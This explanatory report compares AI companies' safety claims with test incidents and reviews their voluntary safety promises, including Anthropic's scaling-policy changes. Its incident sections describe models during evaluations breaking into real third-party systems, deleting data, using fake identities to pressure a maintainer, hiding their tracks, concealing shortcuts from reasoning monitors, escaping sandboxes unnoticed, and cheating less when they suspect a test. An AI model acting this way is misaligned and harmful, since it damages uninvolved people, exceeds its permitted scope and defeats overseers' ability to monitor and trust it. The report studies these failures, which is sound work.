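Models have become reliable enough at narrow, easily checked tasks for some buyers to change how they work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

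## Safety claims compared with tests and incidents

A safety test has to show that a model won't do something it may never have done before, in settings the testers may not have thought of, so it has no answer key like the one for an accuracy test. Providers therefore argue for safety indirectly, by combining several kinds of evidence, and publish the argument in a system card or a risk report.

### The parts of the argument

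Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams plan demanding research projects with the model's help, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the older Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

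Behavioral tests measure what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. Anthropic's automated assessment covers conduct such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. A model can do well on these tests and still have dangerous abilities, or do poorly without having them.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards (filters and monitors around the model) against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), this allows the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The safety claim for Fable therefore covers the model and its safeguards together.

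System cards do include unfavorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards used in the released product, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has introduced safety cases for its most advanced models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar form.

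### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The first are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers and that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe undetected misalignment across all settings, but if one did, it thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It expects undetected misalignment that appears only in some settings to cause little harm, and thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in that case. Finally, it claims that it has considered the right threats and that it is unlikely that anyone deliberately built misalignment into a model.

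Anthropic gives four reasons for calling hidden misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of how they behave. It says each reason alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the reasons being at least partly independent. For example, if the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 30% and each reason cuts it by two-thirds, four independent reasons would bring it down to 0.4%. But if the tests of earlier models and of the current ones share a blind spot, those two reasons count as one, and the chance is 1.1%.

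### "Low rather than very low"

Anthropic concludes its safety argument with a risk rating. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it wrote, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the same change from the August risk report. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating.

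The rating of "low" has no probability attached, so it might mean a chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000, a difference that would matter to an insurer or a government. The rating also covers only catastrophic harm from misalignment, not a wrong dose in a medical note or a criminal's use of the model for fraud.

Anthropic lists four ways its assessment could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. The models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. And some misalignment that appears only in certain settings might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

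The company also decides when the evidence is strong enough to change a rating. Mowshowitz thinks these decisions are usually good but come down to "vibes", and he disputes one of them. METR, the evaluation group, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic had given the lack of a sustained twofold acceleration as one reason for rating that model below its threshold for automated research. METR's estimate leaves open whether the true figure is above or below two, but Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

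### Claude's attacks on real systems

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the model's level of misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". On 30 July, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests.

Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September and added a fourth incident, from January. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret data from a practice machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products.

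| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | It broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realized they were real. |
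| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic first said these incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, since Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. By September the company had withdrawn that explanation. Engineers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding run were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

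Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The research model's decision to stop was less encouraging than it first seemed, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

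The incidents are strong evidence against the June claim. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The four incidents happened in tests that the company regularly runs before release, so it may already have had some of the evidence when it announced Mythos 5.

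The incidents are weaker evidence against the released products. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic ran these checks itself, after it knew what to look for.

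After the first scan missed the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as severe. In the four incidents, it found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents.

### The UK institute's test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a worse incident in its own tests of models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

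In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the behavior began, and stopped all runs within about an hour.

This time AISI deliberately gave the models internet access to measure what they could do with an attacker's usual tools. Some instructions were also misconfigured, which made the challenge falsely appear impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

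AISI's incidents included both forms of conduct that Anthropic had not found in its own. After someone publicly challenged the code, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. A provider's statement that it has never seen a behavior can therefore quickly become outdated when someone else runs a different test.

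How often a model misbehaves also depends on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts from its own tests, the three incidents involved only six runs. Most of those transcripts probably came from runs with no open connection or easier tasks, so neither figure predicts how often a customer's agent would misbehave. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

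Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

Other providers also had incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Four large providers were affected within a few months, so one company's training is unlikely to explain the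 incidents.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many safety arguments rely on monitors that read what a model writes while it works on a task. These monitors are useful only if the writing reflects what the model does, and training can easily weaken that connection.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Its decision to publish the figures makes the rest of its account easier to trust.

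Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in December 2026 that AISI had found GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

AISI also instructed models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The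 test measured what the model can do on request, but the result weakens any argument that monitors would notice if a model escaped unasked.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the source of these results, says that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". It still recommends monitoring, because this is one of the main ways to stop an agent before it does harm.

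### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. The paper also warns that oversight is getting more difficult. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

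A model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test would still give valid results. The trouble starts when suspicion changes its behavior, because testers then measure a mixture of two rates:

measured rate = (share of runs with suspicion × rate of misconduct with suspicion) + (share without suspicion × rate of misconduct without it)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of customers' ordinary runs, the rate in use will be 9.1%, nearly seven times as high. More test runs of the same kind would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use.

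Some evidence suggests that recent models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

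Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse than they would in real use. In the cyber incidents, the models often did harm after concluding that nothing around them was real, so a simulated test could exaggerate how often they would attack a target they knew was real. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models behave worse in real use.

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. The score was 6 out of 10 or higher in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers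 therefore have to decide for themselves how much to discount the good results.

### Lower rates of misconduct in newer models

Newer Claude models have behaved much better in tests that imitate the incidents. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported those results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The table lists both tests' results with the evaluation awareness scores that cheema took from the system card.

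| Model | Severe harm in the copied exercise | Used items from outside the sandbox | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 80% | 39% | not given |
| Opus 5 | about 30% | not given | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | not given | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | not given | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | not given | 3.1% | 43% |

In the table, misconduct fell as awareness of tests rose. Training may have made the models behave better, or they may have become better at noticing when they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree on which explanation accounts for the improvement.

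Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning seen in the incidents, and that such reasoning had generally declined across its released models. The fall from 39% to about 3% is also far larger than the differences in awareness scores among the scored models. But no score is available for Mythos 5 itself, and every harmful action by the newer models in the copied exercise came after their output had correctly described the exercise as simulated.

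Even if the improvement is entirely real, about 30% is a high rate for severe harm. Anthropic calls the rates concerning and is unsure how well the simulation predicts behavior on real systems.

### A shelved model and two pauses

A provider's tests are more convincing if bad results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

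Giving up a planned release costs a company revenue and lets competitors get ahead, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence of serious testing than a favorable system card. The decision does not show that the safety standard was high enough, since OpenAI set the standard itself. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

OpenAI also interrupted its research twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

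*Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes OpenAI made afterward. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. These measures address the kind of failure that caused the pause. The pause also confirms that containment had failed at least once while the company was already on alert after the summer's incidents.

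Similarly, AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and monitoring during each run, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nearly all the evidence in a system card comes from the company that wants to release the model. Outside evaluators reduce this problem, but how much they help depends on what they can see and publish.

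METR tested Mythos 5.2 before release without payment, mainly through the API and with some further information from Anthropic. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified answers. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. That is a reasonable way to catch factual errors or protect secrets, but readers can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

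Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to closer scrutiny. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the findings concern a model about to be released.

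METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both parties agree, although Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

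Better access can change what an evaluator is able to conclude. METR's 23 September comments on Mythos 5.2 were based on limited information. For its view of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a separate assessment from early November. That assessment drew on much more internal information and covered an early version of the same model.

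## Whether companies have kept their public safety promises

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR's staff access. Much of what providers do about catastrophic risk likewise depends on voluntary promises to the public or to a government.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed in July and eight in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

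Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. The commitment to protect model weights (a model's parameters, which a thief could copy and run) became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise of "advancing privacy".

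The average score was 53%.

| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9% at one point, but 17% fits their other figures. The best three have six points together, and Google and Amazon can have at most one each, so the companies scored at most eight of a possible 48 points.

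A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that did the work without disclosing it gets the same score as one that did nothing, so the study measures visible rather than actual compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and silence about that one is itself a breach. Companies may stay silent about how they protect model weights simply for security, since a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

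The scoring can also be too generous. Watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-made audio and images, had the highest average score, at 92%. But half the companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Full marks for watermarking are worth four points, more than a third of the 11 points needed for a total score of 37%. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children for its partnerships with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

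Some results reflect commercial incentives. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. They did so through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership itself earned some points, and the members include the largest developers, which publish the most, so the gap doesn't show that joining the forum makes a company keep its promises. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that had been testing its models for years got the same credit as one that started after signing.

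### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

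In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. At least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had therefore not published one a year after the deadline.

The frameworks that do exist are often weak, so a company can meet the Seoul deadline with a document that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally failed to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or to name the model abilities that would make them pause development.

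The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, and includes companies' research and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while five others, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades reflect both what companies promised and what the graders think they should do, so a D does not show that a company broke a promise. The institute also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, which probably influences its choice of criteria.

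### Late and missing safety reports

Promises tied to a date or an event are much easier to audit. Under the 2023 commitments, companies were to publish safety reports on significant new models. In 2025, several reports came late or not at all.

- Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its first model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later.
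- OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.
- xAI published a draft safety framework in February and promised a final version within three months, but took until August. It released Grok 4 in July and published the model card in August.

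The companies had some excuse, since Google called its release experimental and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. But each company decides what counts as experimental or as the frontier, and a report that arrives weeks late doesn't help people decide whether to adopt the model at launch.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several of its own lapses that it found in an October 2024 review. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies publish a list like this. However, Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and it later relaxed a far more important promise in a similar way.

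### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

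Anthropic's promise always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception considerably, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

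Anthropic kept the promise when it first became relevant. In May 2025, when it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, it activated the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In the same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer included protection against sophisticated insiders.

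Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced the general promise with separate statements of what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves is now only a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

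In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic sets the goals, which are not binding, and publicly grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

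### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on every company that builds powerful AI. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

The argument depends on competitors being close behind and less careful, and on Anthropic doing more good at the frontier than it would by stopping. Its obvious weakness is that any company can use it. If each company refuses to pause because the others won't, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer to.

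Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons when it announced the new version. First, it had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and those tests can't show that the risk is high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

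Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could be "extremely damaging to the company", with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be ready, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

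This is a serious admission about the old policy, because the company's own employees decided whether a threshold had been crossed, and the company would be penalized if it had. Removing the penalty should make the risk assessments more honest but also less valuable, because finding that a threshold has been crossed no longer triggers that penalty.

Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies would all stop if they could trust each other. He believes some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He says he wouldn't want Anthropic to build high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but he doesn't want the company to be committed to pausing alone.

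### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping the promise. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have drawn heavy public criticism, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Admitting to high risk in a report while justifying a release will not have the same effect.

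Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. Or it could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

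Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys very capable models. The new policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if a model is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, so they conclude it will "effectively be grading its own homework". They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

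### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken a promise by changing the policy. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He argued that if the promise had depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have written that explicitly into the policy. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when making career decisions. Mowshowitz also concluded, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on.

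Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing had discussed exceptions and government regulation rather than voluntary pauses. He accepted that the claims about reliance probably had some truth, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

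Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it. Critics do not allege that it released a model without the required safeguards while the promise was in force. But people rely on such a promise because they expect the company to be tempted not to pause, so it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when keeping it looks too burdensome. The exceptions in the footnotes don't excuse employees who described the promise as binding. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, still contain a similar promise.

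The dispute has continued to affect Anthropic's reputation. In November 2026, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organizers cited the February decision as one reason, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

### When Anthropic must still delay

Two conditions for a delay remain, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

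The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the same argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

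Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only one of the competitors can show that its model is safe. Neither condition applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. A pause would disadvantage Anthropic most in this kind of race, which is also the kind its critics fear most. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies.

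Anthropic has changed the policy four times since February, as the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances; clarifies the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
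| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; limits who sees the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees |

The changes to the research threshold affect the pause, because a model counts as highly capable only once it crosses that threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic would have to find either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is a demanding test. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the overall gain is ninefold. A year at double speed has to fit in two such gains:

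9 × 9 = 81-fold gain

Anthropic also said it would not consider the second test met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A delay would then not be required. Anthropic said this is because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not suggest.

Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 as still below the threshold in November, but delayed its next model anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had postponed training its next generation by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

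The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. It also suggests that a short delay is less damaging than the company feared, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. But six weeks is much less than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but the policy contains no such promise. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

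### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

Other companies' frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

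Google DeepMind included a looser clause in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google could use this exception before a competitor released anything dangerous, and it did not have to announce that it was doing so.

The main difference from Anthropic's current policy is that OpenAI started from its full safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Anthropic did the same until February 2026, but now, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts from a lower level and adds stronger measures if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. A company that has to announce an exception faces public criticism when it uses one, but it has nothing to announce if it never adopted the stronger measure. Anthropic's one safeguard against this applies when it relies on competitors'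 behavior to justify a high-risk decision. It must then explain the comparison in its risk report and get approval from its board and its trust.

Under any of these clauses, one careless developer can weaken the promises of several careful ones. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay safer than the other developer, but that still allows very weak safeguards if the other developer has almost none.

### From promise to legal duty

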